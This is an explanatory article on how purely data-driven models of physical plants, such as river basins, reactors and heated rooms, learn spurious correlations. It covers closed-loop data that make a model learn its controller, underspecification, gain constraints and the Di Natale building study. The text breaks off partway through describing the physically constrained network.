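# Spurious correlations in data-driven models of physical systems, and the physically impossible predictions they cause

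## How a model can fit sensor records and still be physically wrong

In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added a 120 mm rainstorm to the input weather data for a neural network that forecasts river flow. For a later day, the network predicted 0.18 mm less runoff than it had without the storm, which would not happen in any real river basin.

The network with the rain problem was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries an internal state along a time series and can therefore track conditions such as how wet the ground has become. It is a purely data-driven model, meaning that its relation between inputs and output comes only from fitting records, with no physical law built in. Engineers and scientists use data-driven models to predict the temperature of a room, the level in a tank, the flow of a river or the motion of a robot without writing equations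 for every pipe or hillside, and the predictions are often very good. In hydrology, Li and colleagues note, deep networks predict as well as or better than models built from physical processes. A hybrid model combines fitted components with built-in physical structure, such as a store of water that can release only what it holds.

A physically impossible prediction is an output that no state of the real system could produce, because it breaks a conservation law, a bound, the order of cause and effect, or the known direction of a response. Physical consistency means that a model's outputs, and their response to changed inputs, agree with stated physical laws. Many impossible predictions come from spurious correlations, which are statistical relations that hold in the training regime but do not reflect how the predicted quantity responds to the input. The training regime is the range and combinations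 of conditions that the training records cover, including control actions. For example, the log of a heated building reflects both the weather and the thermostat's response to it.

### What a low error on held-out records means

Suppose a logger records inputs x (rainfall, valve position, outdoor temperature) and an output y at N points in time. Fitting a function f means choosing its parameters to minimize the average squared error, (1/N) Σ (y − f(x))². This expression includes no physical laws, so a function that relies on a habit of the plant's operators can have the same error as one that captures the right mechanism.

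To check that a model has not merely memorised its records, modellers fit it on some of them and measure its error on the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about average performance on future data from the same distribution, and it covers no other distribution. If a modeller draws the held-out hours at random from one winter of a building's log, those hours share their weather, occupants and thermostat schedule with the training hours. A model that uses a relation produced only by the thermostat schedule therefore has a lower error on the held-out hours as well as on the training hours.

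Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics*, point out that shuffling together data from different environments makes it hard for a model to learn which relations stay stable across them. They also distinguish two kinds of distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not their relation to the output, while mechanism shift changes the relation itself, as when deposits build up in a heat exchanger and it transfers less heat at the same flow.

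Covariate shift can reduce a model's accuracy even though the physics has not changed. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested climate emulators, which are fast learned substitutes for parts of a climate simulation, on seasons absent from their training data. The emulators lost accuracy systematically, even though the atmosphere obeys the same laws in January and July.

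Held-out accuracy can help rank models for use outside the training distribution. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite earlier work in which, under certain constraints, models that did better inside the distribution also tended to do better outside it. But the ranking can hold even when the size of the error changes, and a dam operator needs to know the size of the error. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that high accuracy on historical data may give a false sense of security in disaster preparedness and infrastructure planning. It also notes that many climate models are first trained on simulations that contain future scenarios, so a test on "unseen" future conditions may include conditions that were in the training data.

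### Where spurious correlations come from

In their survey, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as a relation that is either coincidental or due to an external variable. Coincidence matters most in short records, where sampling noise can pass for a pattern. In a plant (the physical system being controlled, such as a room, a tank or a reactor) longer records do not cure the problem, because the way the plant runs keeps producing the same misleading relations. Five sources recur:

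- A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the output and so makes them move together. Box (1966), in *Use and Abuse of Regression*, used a chemical process as his example: an unsuspected impurity lowers the yield and also causes frothing, operators raise the pressure to suppress the froth, and the records then link high pressure to low yield although pressure has no effect on yield.
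- Under feedback, or closed-loop operation, a controller sets the input according to the measured output. A controller that opens the inlet valve whenever a tank runs low fills the log with open valves and low levels, and the same pattern can lead a room model to predict cooling when the heating is on.
- Inputs that always move together leave their separate effects undetermined, as with two pumps on a single switch.
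- A proxy stands in for the real cause. The calendar month predicts snowmelt floods well until a warm spring melts the snow in March instead of May.
- A range never visited can hide a change in the relation. Water between 10 and 30 °C becomes denser as it cools, and a model fitted to that range will extend the trend to 1 °C, although water below 4 °C expands as it cools.

A larger or better network does not remove every spurious correlation. In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) list selective data collection, too many network parameters and irrelevant inputs as causes of spurious correlation in learned models of motion, but note that the problem can persist even after all of these are addressed. Their example is the friction between a robot and the floor. If friction drifts over the day and no sensor records it,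 the model can only attribute the changed motion to the variables it has.

### How little of the possible range the records cover

Even a long sensor record can leave most combinations of conditions unobserved. Suppose six variables describe a river basin: precipitation, temperature, evaporative demand, and the water held in soil, snow and groundwater. Dividing the range of each into ten bins gives 10⁶ = 1,000,000 combinations. Forty years of daily records contain 14,610 samples, which would cover at most 1.5% of the combinations even if every day fell into a different one. Li and colleagues calculate this bound in presenting their benchmark for hydrologic models. The true share is lower because real days resemble one another.

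Faster sampling helps only to a limited extent. Hourly logging over the same forty years yields about 350,000 samples, but most of them fall in the same bin as the sample from the hour before. Adding two more variables with ten bins each raises the number of combinations to 100 million, of which the hourly record could cover at most 0.35%.

The arithmetic overstates the problem somewhat, because many of the million combinations never occur (deep snow at 30 °C, for instance), and a model that has the right smooth relation does not need a sample in every bin. Even so, a long record does not by itself test the model in every condition it might have to handle. Control reduces the coverage further. A good controller holds the plant near a target, so the log contains thousands of nearly identical hours, and a new control strategy can then move the plant away from those conditions. Tomar and colleagues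 note that changing a robot's control policy can lead to completely unexplored parts of the state space.

### Underspecification

The fitted function still returns a number in regions with no records, so something other than the records must determine that number. D'Amour and colleagues call a modelling procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally low held-out error.

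Suppose two pumps share one switch and each delivers 3 litres per second. The log then contains only flows of 0, with both pumps off, and 6, with both on. A linear model, flow = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂, where u is 1 for a running pump and 0 for an idle one, fits the log perfectly whenever a₁ + a₂ = 6. The correct coefficients are 3 and 3. Coefficients of 10 and −4 fit equally well, but the model then predicts that the second pump, running alone, would drive 4 litres per second backwards. A longer log of the same two situations would not reveal the error, because that takes data from one pump running alone.

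D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which a model with the correct equations fits the early data but can still predict the wrong peak. The standard model of an epidemic divides N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. New infections occur at the rate βSI/N and recoveries at the rate I/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early records determine only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 1.1 with D = 1 day and β = 0.15 with D = 20 days. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is about 0.4% for the one-day infection and about 30% for the twenty-day infection. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations,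 pairs that fitted the early data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the pair that the fitting returned depended on the starting value of D in the search.

Other spurious correlations do improve the fit, so any model with the lowest possible error has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call these cases structural failures. Box's reactor is an example as long as nobody measures the impurity, because a model that ignored pressure would then predict the yield less accurately. In the pump example, a correct model would have been equally accurate, but nothing in the fitting procedure favored it.

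Training the same network several times with different random seeds is a rough way to tell which problem a model has. If the copies agree on held-out records but disagree under changed conditions, the records don't contain enough information to determine how the system behaves under those conditions. If the copies all fail in the same way, the failure is probably structural. Agreement alone proves little, because the network's design may give every copy the same bias.

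The held-out score probably gives almost no help in choosing among such near-equal models, which are all close to the best achievable score. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different members of groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The predictors performed about equally well on the mostly British population that the training data came from, but their performance varied far more on other people. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. This seems to conflict with the finding that better models inside the training distribution tend to be better outside it, but both results probably hold, because the held-out score still separates poor models from good ones.

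*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the share of a class of models, by volume, that fits both training and validation data but makes different predictions elsewhere. This share depends on the model class as well as the records, and the choice of network can matter a good deal. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) compares several networks trained on the same simulations of two reacting, diffusing chemicals. The training runs began from randomly perturbed states and the test runs from lines and blobs. Two of the networks, me-UNet and KAN-UNet, still produced qualitatively correct patterns, while several others showed much larger errors on at least one of the two simulated systems. Failure outside the training conditions is therefore not inevitable, but these were clean simulated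 data with no controller in the loop and no unmeasured impurity, and plant logs are rarely free of either.

### Observing an input and setting it

Whether a spurious correlation does harm depends on what the prediction is for. In Box's reactor, suppose the impurity z lowers the yield to 80 − 2z per cent, and the operators respond to the froth by setting the pressure to 5 + z bar. Eliminating z gives yield = 90 − 2 × pressure. This formula fits every record exactly, and it will keep predicting yield from pressure as long as the operators set the pressure this way.

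Suppose a manager uses the formula to choose the pressure. On a day when the impurity is at 3, the pressure is 8 bar and the yield is 74%. The manager lowers the pressure to 6 bar, expecting the yield to rise to 78%, but it stays at 74% and the reactor froths.

The formula correctly predicted the yield at an observed pressure of 6 bar, but the manager had asked what the yield would be if someone set the pressure to 6 bar. In causal inference, the notation for the first quantity is E[y | p = 6] and for the second E[y | do(p = 6)]. The two differ whenever something else influences both pressure and yield. In *Quality Quandaries*, three decades after his first paper on the subject, Box (1996) repeated the warning for happenstance data, his term for records that no designed experiment produced. A regression on such data may be useful for predicting future values of a series and still be totally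 misleading about causes.

A controller that relies on a model predicts the output for each candidate action and picks the action with the best result. For that it needs the gain, which is how much the plant's output changes when an input is set one unit higher. In the reactor, the gain from pressure to yield is zero, but the regression estimates it as −2 percentage points per bar. The direct remedy is excitation, which means deliberately varying an input, independently of the disturbances, to measure its effect. If the operators chose between two pressures by coin flip for a few weeks, regardless of the froth, the link between impurity and pressure would disappear from the data and the estimated gain would settle near zero. Excitation produces off-target product and is sometimes risky, so ordinary operating logs contain little of it.

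### Kinds of impossible output

A single run of a model can reveal some impossible outputs, such as a broken mass or energy balance. The balance residual is inflow minus outflow and change in storage, and it is zero if mass or energy is conserved. If a modelled tank takes in 100 litres, releases 60 and gains 50, the residual is −10 litres, which means the model has created 10 litres. Computing the residual requires every term, so a model that outputs only river flow cannot be checked this way. Its predicted flow may match observations closely even if the model does not conserve water. Li and colleagues fitted a simple model that lost 15% of its incoming water, and it still scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the observed flow, compared with 0.97 for a version that conserved water.

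Values outside their physical bounds are easier to spot because each can simply be checked against a known limit. Examples include a negative concentration, a tank holding more than its capacity, and more evaporation than the available energy allows.

A response in the wrong direction can stay hidden in any single run, because each output may look reasonable by itself. Finding it takes a response test, which means running the model twice with one input changed and checking which way the output moves. The added rainstorm was such a test. The test applies only where physics fixes the sign of the response when everything else is held constant. For example, more heating power cannot cool a room, but whether a warmer day raises a river depends on whether there is snow to melt.

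Detecting effects that precede their causes also requires a paired run. If adding a storm on day 100 changes the predicted flow on day 99, the model has used information from the future. This can happen in a network that takes in a whole stretch of the record at once. A network that reads the series strictly forwards, such as a one-directional LSTM, cannot do this unless its inputs were smoothed with an average that includes later days.

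A prediction can be physically possible and still badly wrong, so passing physical checks does not establish accuracy. For example, a forecast that puts a flood at half its real height may still conserve water, keep every water store within its limits and respond to rain in the right direction.

An impossible output does not always come from a spurious correlation. When the true concentration is near zero, a network with no lower limit on its output will sometimes predict a slightly negative value through ordinary random error. Models built from physical equations can also exceed physical limits. Li and colleagues found one that let soil water reach 363 mm in a profile that could hold 320 mm. The LSTM that predicted less runoff after a storm is an uncertain case because it ran on an invented river basin with substitutes for some of its usual inputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such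 a test cannot always distinguish a violation of physics from a model working far outside its training data.

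## A plant under feedback: the model that learns its controller

In Box's reactor, the operators reacted to froth rather than to the yield. A thermostat reacts to the output itself, the room temperature, and this is enough to make a data-driven model predict that heating cools the room. Records made under feedback, called closed-loop data, are also very common. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) suggests that most closed-loop data probably come from normal operation with the controller switched on, and its examples include heating systems and water treatment. In engineering, system identification means estimating a model of a plant from its recorded inputs and outputs.

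### Deriving the wrong sign

Let y be the room's deviation from its target temperature in °C, and let u be the deviation of the heating power from its usual level in kW. If each reading comes after the room has settled, then

y = b·u + d

Here b is the gain and d is the disturbance, meaning the temperature change that weather, open windows and occupants would cause if the heating stayed fixed. The controller adds heat when the room is cold:

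u = −K·y + r

K is the strength of the controller's reaction, and r is the excitation, independent of d. Solving the two equations together gives

y = (b·r + d) / (1 + bK)

u = (r − K·d) / (1 + bK)

A cold spell makes d negative, which lowers y and raises u, so the record links high heating power with low temperature. Excitation works the other way, because a positive r raises both. A linear regression of y on u returns the covariance of the two divided by the variance of u:

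slope = (b·var(r) − K·var(d)) / (var(r) + K²·var(d))

Without excitation, var(r) is zero, so b drops out of the formula and the slope is −1/K. The regression has recovered the controller's rule, u = −K·y, solved for y. A room with a stronger or weaker heater would give the same slope.

With some excitation, the slope is a weighted average of the plant's gain b and the controller's −1/K. The weight on b is var(r) / (var(r) + K²·var(d)). Suppose that b = 2 °C/kW, K = 0.5 kW/°C and the standard deviation of d is 3 °C. The results for four levels of excitation are:

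| Standard deviation of r (kW) | Weight on the plant's gain | Regression slope (°C/kW) | Share of the variance in y explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −2.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | −1.6 | 64% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | +1.2 | 36% |

Without excitation, the regression gives a slope with the wrong sign but fits perfectly, because every point in the record and every held-out point from the same period lies on the line y = −2u. With 3 kW of excitation, the slope has the right sign, but the regression explains only 36% of the variance. The excitation would need a standard deviation of about 6.5 kW to bring the slope within 10% of the true gain.

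More data only reduces the random scatter around the wrong value, because the formula already describes an endlessly long record. The slope turns positive only when the standard deviation of r exceeds √(K/b) times that of d. Tighter control raises this threshold, from 1.5 kW for this controller to 3 kW for one that reacts four times as strongly.

Control engineers knew of the problem by the 1970s. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) considered methods that estimate a plant from the correlations or frequency spectra of u and y without specifying which causes which. In a simple loop without added excitation, these methods return the inverse of the feedback. Gustavsson and colleagues credit the observation to several earlier authors, including Box and MacGregor.

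### Why measuring the disturbance is not enough

Measuring d, perhaps with an outdoor thermometer, and giving it to the model as a second input is not enough to identify the true coefficients when r = 0. The equations then reduce to u = −0.25d and y = 0.5d, so the two inputs are always proportional. A model y = αu + βd fits every record perfectly if β = 0.5 + 0.25α. The true coefficients (2, 1) satisfy this condition, but so do (−2, 0), with which the model predicts that heating cools the room and the weather has no effect.

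The model is underspecified, as it was with the two pumps on one switch, but here a controller links the inputs. Many fitting procedures favor small coefficients when several sets fit equally well. The set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is about (−0.12, 0.47), so choosing it also gives the heating gain the wrong sign.

The measurement becomes useful once something breaks the fixed link between u and d. If someone retunes the controller to K = 1 for part of the record, that part follows u = −d/3 and y = d/3, and only the coefficients (2, 1) fit both parts. A little independent excitation r has the same effect. Any amount is enough in a noise-free record, but with real sensors a very small r leaves the estimate uncertain.

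### What happens when a controller uses the model

Suppose the room is 2 °C too cold and an engineer replaces the thermostat with a controller that relies on the fitted gain of −2. To warm the room by 2 °C, the controller cuts the heater's power by 1 kW. The room cools by 2 °C and is now 4 °C below its target. The controller then cuts another 2 kW, and the error doubles at each step until the heater is off.

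A controller can still be unsafe when the estimated slope has the right sign. With the slope of +1.2 from the last row of the table, the controller adds 1.67 kW to correct the same error. The room warms by 3.3 °C, overshooting by 1.3 °C, and later corrections bring it to the target. If the estimated gain were below 1, half its true value, each overshoot would be larger than the error before it. To avoid this, the training record needs excitation with a standard deviation of at least 2.6 kW, assuming the controller is designed to remove the whole error in one step. A controller that removes only part of the error at each step can tolerate a less accurate estimate of the gain's size, but it still pushes the temperature away from the target if the sign is wrong.

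As with Box's formula, the fault stays hidden as long as the old controller is running. Real records also link heating with cold because heating runs most in the coldest months. A controller that searches a model for the cheapest way to warm a room is likely to find an error that makes warmth appear free.

### Direct identification

Direct identification fits a model from u to y as if the data came from an open-loop experiment, with no feedback from output to input. The regression above is the simplest version, and it failed partly because it ignored time. In a real room, this hour's heating affects the next hour's temperature, and the controller sets that heating before the next hour's disturbance arrives. If each hour's disturbance were unrelated to the last, it would also be unrelated to the heating set before it, and a regression of temperature on the previous hour's heating could find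 the right gain even under feedback.

But cold weather lasts for days. The next hour's disturbance resembles the present one, to which the controller has already reacted, so the bias returns. A noise model can correct this by describing how the disturbance carries over from one hour to the next. If the noise model is right, the only unexplained part of the temperature is what nobody could have predicted when the controller acted, and this part is unrelated to the heating.

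Gustavsson and colleagues showed that direct methods of this kind give correct estimates in several feedback cases. They also found that feedback does not necessarily make the estimates less accurate. In *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, Ljung and Forssell (1999) analysed the bias that remains and how the choice of noise model can avoid it. This choice is difficult in practice because real disturbances rarely follow a simple formula.

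Even a correct noise model cannot always make up for missing excitation. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example that applies to a room that retains some of its warmth. Suppose next hour's temperature deviation is 0.8 times the present one plus 0.5 times the heating, apart from random disturbances, and the controller sets u = −0.4y. The deviation then shrinks to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of its value each hour. A model with coefficients 0.4 and −0.5 gives the same result, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The recorded data cannot rule out this second model, even though it describes a room that loses heat faster and a heater that cools it.

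Knowing K does not help here, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out, but switching between two controller settings does. If the controller used u = −y for part of the time, the room would keep 0.3 of its deviation each hour during that time, while the false model predicts 0.9.

### Indirect identification

Indirect identification estimates how the output responds to the excitation r with the controller running, then uses the known control law to calculate the plant's response. In the room, regressing y on r gives an unbiased estimate of the slope s = b/(1 + bK) = 1 °C/kW, because r is independent of d. Solving for b gives b = s/(1 − Ks) = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 °C/kW.

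More data does help here. With excitation of 0.5 kW and 100 independent readings, the standard error of s is 0.3, so values of s one standard error either side of 1 give gains from 1.1 to 3.7 °C/kW. With 10,000 readings, the range narrows to between 1.9 and 2.1 °C/kW. Direct regression on the same records would converge on −1.6 as the number of readings grew.

The calculation depends on knowing the controller. If an engineer thinks K is 0.6 when it is 0.5, the estimated gain is 2.5 instead of 2. Pelckmans (2010), in lecture notes on system identification, lists the need to know both the excitation and the control law as the method's drawback. He adds that direct and indirect identification have the same identifiability conditions (when the data can determine the plant). An indirect method therefore cannot identify the plant from a record that lacks the necessary variation.

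If the control law is unknown but r was recorded, a joint method can estimate how both y and u respond to r. In the room, 1 kW of excitation raises the temperature by 1 °C but the actual heating by only 0.5 kW, because the thermostat cuts the other half. Dividing the temperature change by the heating change again gives 2 °C/kW. Srivastava, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *A Dual System-Level Parameterization for Identification from Closed-Loop Data* as the standard extension of the indirect approach to unknown controllers.

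*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) is the classical account of these methods and places them in a single framework. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the record grows. For linear plants and controllers, direct identification is consistent when the noise model is correct and the data are informative enough. Indirect identification doesn't need a correct noise model, but it needs accurate knowledge of the control law, sufficiently varied excitation that is independent of the noise, and a model class that contains the true response.

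### Neural networks trained on closed-loop data

Two recent papers from the same group extend the indirect method to neural networks. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) build each model from a trainable network S and a copy of the known controller. The network learns the response to r, and the copied controller converts that response into a model of the plant. In the heated room, S would be the slope of 1 °C/kW. The combined model is y = S·(u + K·y) = u + 0.5y, which gives y = 2u. The design also guarantees that the original controller can stabilise the learned model, as it did the real plant.

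The main test used a simulated robot that a controller steers towards a target. With weaker excitation, the indirect model explained 94% of the variance in the robot's position when the controller was disconnected. A direct network explained 84%, and a direct model with the same built-in controller explained 89%. With the controller connected, all three explained at least 99%. Stronger excitation raised the scores with the controller disconnected to 98%, 88% and 97% respectively, but also pushed the robot well off its intended path.

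Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, found much larger differences with even weaker excitation. They scored each model on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than predicting the average position, and negative scores are worse. A direct LSTM scored 86 with the controller connected and −170 without it. The indirect model scored 96.5 with the controller and 64 without it. A controller pulls the plant and the model towards the same target, so a test with the controller connected can hide a large model error.

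The LSTM and the indirect model also differ in network design, so that comparison is less than fair. A direct model with the same type of network and the same copied controller as the indirect model scored −28 without the controller, so the training method still made a large difference. These training records contained no measurement noise. The direct models failed because the input contained little besides the controller's reaction.

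Meroi and colleagues tested noise in a separate experiment, with stronger excitation and noise that persisted from one time step to the next. At the highest noise level, the direct model with the copied controller scored 88 with the controller connected, and the indirect model scored 83. Without the controller, their scores fell to −7 and 61. An engineer who tested the models only under the existing controller would have chosen the worse model of the robot. The direct models' errors also correlated with the measurement noise in the training records, which suggests that they had fitted some of the noise as if it were motion.

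In another experiment the plant was unstable, and without its controller a small deviation would roughly quadruple at each step. Both direct methods learned models that wrongly predicted the plant would stay stable on its own. This error would be dangerous if an operator relied on such a model to decide whether the controller could safely be off for a few minutes. In 10 of 40 training runs, the ordinary direct network also learned a model that the original controller could not stabilise, even though that controller had stabilised the real plant throughout the recording.

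The indirect method also has limits. With nonlinear plants, noise still causes some bias. Meroi and colleagues show that this bias is of second order, so halving a small amount of noise cuts it to about a quarter. The method also cannot make up for a missing measurement. When floor friction varied from place to place, an indirect model without a friction map scored 42 on unfamiliar floors, against 87 for one with the map. Making the network without the map 15 times larger did not improve it. All of these results come from simulations in which the control law was known perfectly, which may not be the case in plants with manual overrides and sticking valves.

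### Gain constraints in process control

By around 2000, companies were installing neural networks in process controllers, and wrong gains had become a practical concern. *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (Hartman, 2000) addressed this by constraining the gains during training. An engineer sets these limits in advance on how the output may respond to an input, for example that more heating must never lower the temperature. The idea also became a commercial product feature, and Pavilion Technologies owned a US patent on it, *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* (Gerules, Hartman and Piche, 2006).

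In 2003, Turner and Guiver, two engineers at the rival company AspenTech, argued in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* that neural networks should never directly control a manufacturing plant. They warned of "model gain inversion", in which the model's gain has the wrong sign and the controller closes valves it should open. They objected that Hartman's method checks the gain at only a tiny sample of possible inputs and guarantees nothing between them. They also claimed that every neural network installed on an industrial process needed safeguards, such as hard limits on its gain or a second model to take over where data were sparse.

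Their alternative builds the limit into the form of the model. One of its basic functions is log(cosh x) + 1.1x, whose slope is tanh x + 1.1. Since tanh x lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1 and never changes sign. When a model combines many such functions, an engineer can use the fitted weights to calculate limits on the overall gain and enforce them during training. Outside the range of the data, the model continues in a nearly straight line.

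Turner and Guiver report more than 30 uses in polymer production, including a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany. But they were promoting their employer's product, and their evidence consists of gain curves, a simulated change of product grade and a customer's endorsement. It doesn't include a controlled comparison with a constrained neural network.

A constraint can correct the sign of a gain without providing its size. Suppose an engineer fits the room record with no excitation and requires a gain of at least 0.5 °C/kW. The best fit without the constraint is −2, so the constrained fit returns the limit, 0.5. The engineer chose that value, so it provides no information about the heater. A controller using it would add 4 kW to warm the room by 2 °C, but the room would warm by 8 °C.

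The constrained model also looks worse on held-out data. Its typical error is about 1.9 °C, whereas the wrong-sign model has no error on the same record, so a modeller who selected models by held-out error would discard the constrained one. Gain constraints still protect against a reversed response, but the size of the gain has to come from excitation or from physical knowledge of the heater and the room.

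### Checking a record for the controller's signature

If the engineer knows the control law, the quickest check is to calculate r = u + K·y for each reading. If r stays near zero, the heating contains only the controller's reaction. Changes to the target temperature can provide some excitation. With K = 0.5, raising the target by 4 °C adds 2 kW to the heating at first. But these changes must be independent of the disturbance. Lowering the target every night fails this condition because it is also colder outside at night, and so does turning up the heating because a cold front is forecast.

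The engineer can also compare the estimated gain with −1/K. A close match is a strong warning that the model has learned the controller. A mismatch is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because weak excitation moves it only part of the way from −1/K to the true gain. In the table, the estimates −1.6 and +1.2 are both wrong, but only −1.6 looks suspicious.

Comparing records from before and after retuning the controller is a better test. If K doubles from 0.5 to 1 and there is no excitation, the estimated gain changes from −2 to −1, even though the heater has not changed.

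Calculations on old records cannot always identify the plant. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under a fixed linear controller with no added signal, a family of different plants can produce the same relation between input and output. Even perfect predictions then cannot confirm that the fitted model is the right one. The engineer needs either reliable prior knowledge of the plant's structure or an experiment.

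### The cost and risk of a step experiment

The simplest experiment leaves the thermostat on and adds 1 kW to the power it sets. Once the room settles, the temperature should be 1 °C higher and the total heating 0.5 kW higher, which gives the gain of 2 °C/kW. Any temperature rise caused by the added heat is enough to reject the model in which heating cools the room.

One step is rarely enough, because the disturbance still moves this room's temperature by 1.5 °C (one standard deviation) under control. Suppose the engineer compares 20 periods with the extra heating and 20 without it, assigned at random. The expected difference is 1 °C with a standard error of about 0.5 °C, barely enough to establish its sign. If each period lasts a day, the experiment takes 40 days. A 3 kW step would reach similar confidence in about five days, but the room would be 3 °C warmer during the periods with extra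 heating. In a chemical plant, a comparable swing could put days of product outside specification.

Turning the thermostat off doubles the response to a 1 kW step, but it also doubles the effect of the disturbance, so the sign of the gain is no easier to determine. The estimate of its size would be twice as precise for the same step. With the thermostat on, however, the engineer can use a 2 kW step for the same 2 °C change in temperature, and the two experiments are then equally precise. Gustavsson and colleagues note that safety or production requirements often rule out removing the controller. Without it, an unstable plant could leave its safe range within a few steps.

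Very short experiments carry a different risk, which is that refitting can make a model worse. Meroi and colleagues refitted a robot model after simulated wear had increased the drag. With only four noisy test runs, ordinary fitting produced a model that scored 68, while the old model scored 87. A method that kept the new model close to the old one avoided most of this loss, and ordinary fitting caught up at about eight runs.

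The result of a step experiment also applies only near the conditions of the test. Opening a valve further has little effect when it is already almost fully open, and a heater at full power cannot produce more heat. An engineer who plans to run the plant at a new temperature or flow therefore has to measure the gain there too, moving to the new conditions in small steps and agreeing in advance on the limits at which the test will stop.

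## A room model that predicts cooling when the heating is on

A modern neural network fitted to measurements from a real room can also predict that heating cools the room. The room in this case is a bedroom in an apartment in NEST, a research building with several residential and office units in Dübendorf, Switzerland. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) used more than three years of records to forecast the bedroom's temperature over three days, in 288 steps of 15 minutes.

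Water flowing through ceiling panels heats or cools the room, and valves control the flow. The models' inputs were the heating or cooling power, the outdoor temperature, the temperature of the adjoining living room, the sunlight, the day of the week, the month and the time of day. Di Natale and colleagues wanted a model for developing heating controllers, so it also had to predict the temperature under heating schedules never used in the apartment.

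### Why the records never show heating in summer

People heat a building when it is cold and cool it when it is hot. In this apartment, the panels carry hot water in the heating season and cold water in the cooling season, so opening a valve in July can only cool the room. The three years of data cover about 105,000 15-minute intervals but include no example of a bedroom being heated in midsummer.

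The month is therefore a good indicator of whether the panels are heating or cooling. Within the winter, feedback links heating with low temperatures, as in the thermostat equations. A network can explain much of the variation in temperature from the season and the weather without estimating the effect of the heating.

Di Natale and colleagues split the data from each season 80–20 between training and validation, so that both sets contained a fair share of heating and cooling. But neither set contained heating in summer, so wrong predictions for that case would not have raised the validation error.

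### A lower training error and a reversed response

Di Natale and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM, which received all the inputs together, with a network whose structure constrains its response to heating. They trained three copies of each from different random seeds. The mean losses below are squared errors on rescaled temperatures, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Training loss | Validation loss |
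|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 2.17 |
| Constrained network | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The LSTM fitted the training data best, but it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. A simple physical model and the constrained network both predicted temperatures in the correct order for the same changes in power.

The LSTM's validation loss was nearly three times its training loss, a sign of overfitting, or fitting details of the training records that did not recur elsewhere. But this gap does not show that the model's response to heating was reversed. The square root of the validation loss, a measure of typical error, was only about 10% larger for the LSTM than for the constrained network, and many modellers would accept that difference for a simpler design.

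Further training runs make the validation loss look even less useful as a warning. One of five LSTMs reached a validation loss of 1.77, better than two of the six constrained networks. A modeller choosing among those three models by validation loss alone would have picked the LSTM, even though nothing in its structure ensured that heating would raise the predicted temperature.

### How to test the sign

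The sign test starts from a condition on the model's derivatives. Let Pⱼ be the power at step j, with cooling counted as negative power, and let Tₖ be the predicted temperature at a later step k. With all other inputs fixed, the model must satisfy

∂Tₖ/∂Pⱼ > 0 for every j < k

A little more heating or a little less cooling at one step must therefore leave the room warmer at every later step. This condition applies to 41,616 pairs of steps in a three-day forecast. Di Natale and colleagues define similar conditions for the outdoor temperature, the temperature next door and sunlight, since an increase in any of them should also warm the room.

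Neural network software can calculate these derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through every operation in the network. The modeller runs a forecast, picks one predicted temperature and obtains its derivatives with respect to the power at all earlier steps in one backward pass. A negative derivative means the model predicts that slightly more heating at that step would make the room cooler. Checking all 288 predicted temperatures takes 288 backward passes, so a modeller may check only some of them.

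A derivative describes the effect of a very small change. A network may correctly predict that slightly more power than recorded makes the room warmer, yet wrongly predict that going from zero to full power makes it cooler. A response test checks large changes directly by comparing the predictions for two power schedules. If one schedule supplies at least as much heat as the other at every moment, its predicted temperature must never be lower. The test does not require access to the network's internal calculations, so it also works on a commercial model.

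In Dübendorf, Di Natale and colleagues ran their constrained network with the recorded heating, with only the first half of it, with only the second half, and with none. Each half supplied roughly the same total power. They then subtracted the temperatures predicted without heating from those predicted in the other runs. The differences rose as soon as heating began and fell slowly back after it stopped. Some predicted temperatures exceeded 30 °C, well outside the room's usual range, but the network still correctly predicted that heating would warm the room.

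### A network whose structure fixes the sign

The constrained network calculates the room temperature as the sum of two parts:

Tₖ = Dₖ + Eₖ

D is the free part. It starts at the measured temperature, and at each step a neural network f, with an LSTM at its core, adds a change that depends on D itself and on the sunlight and calendar inputs x:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ + f(Dₖ, xₖ)

E is an energy accumulator. It starts at zero, gains heat from the panels and loses heat to colder surroundings:

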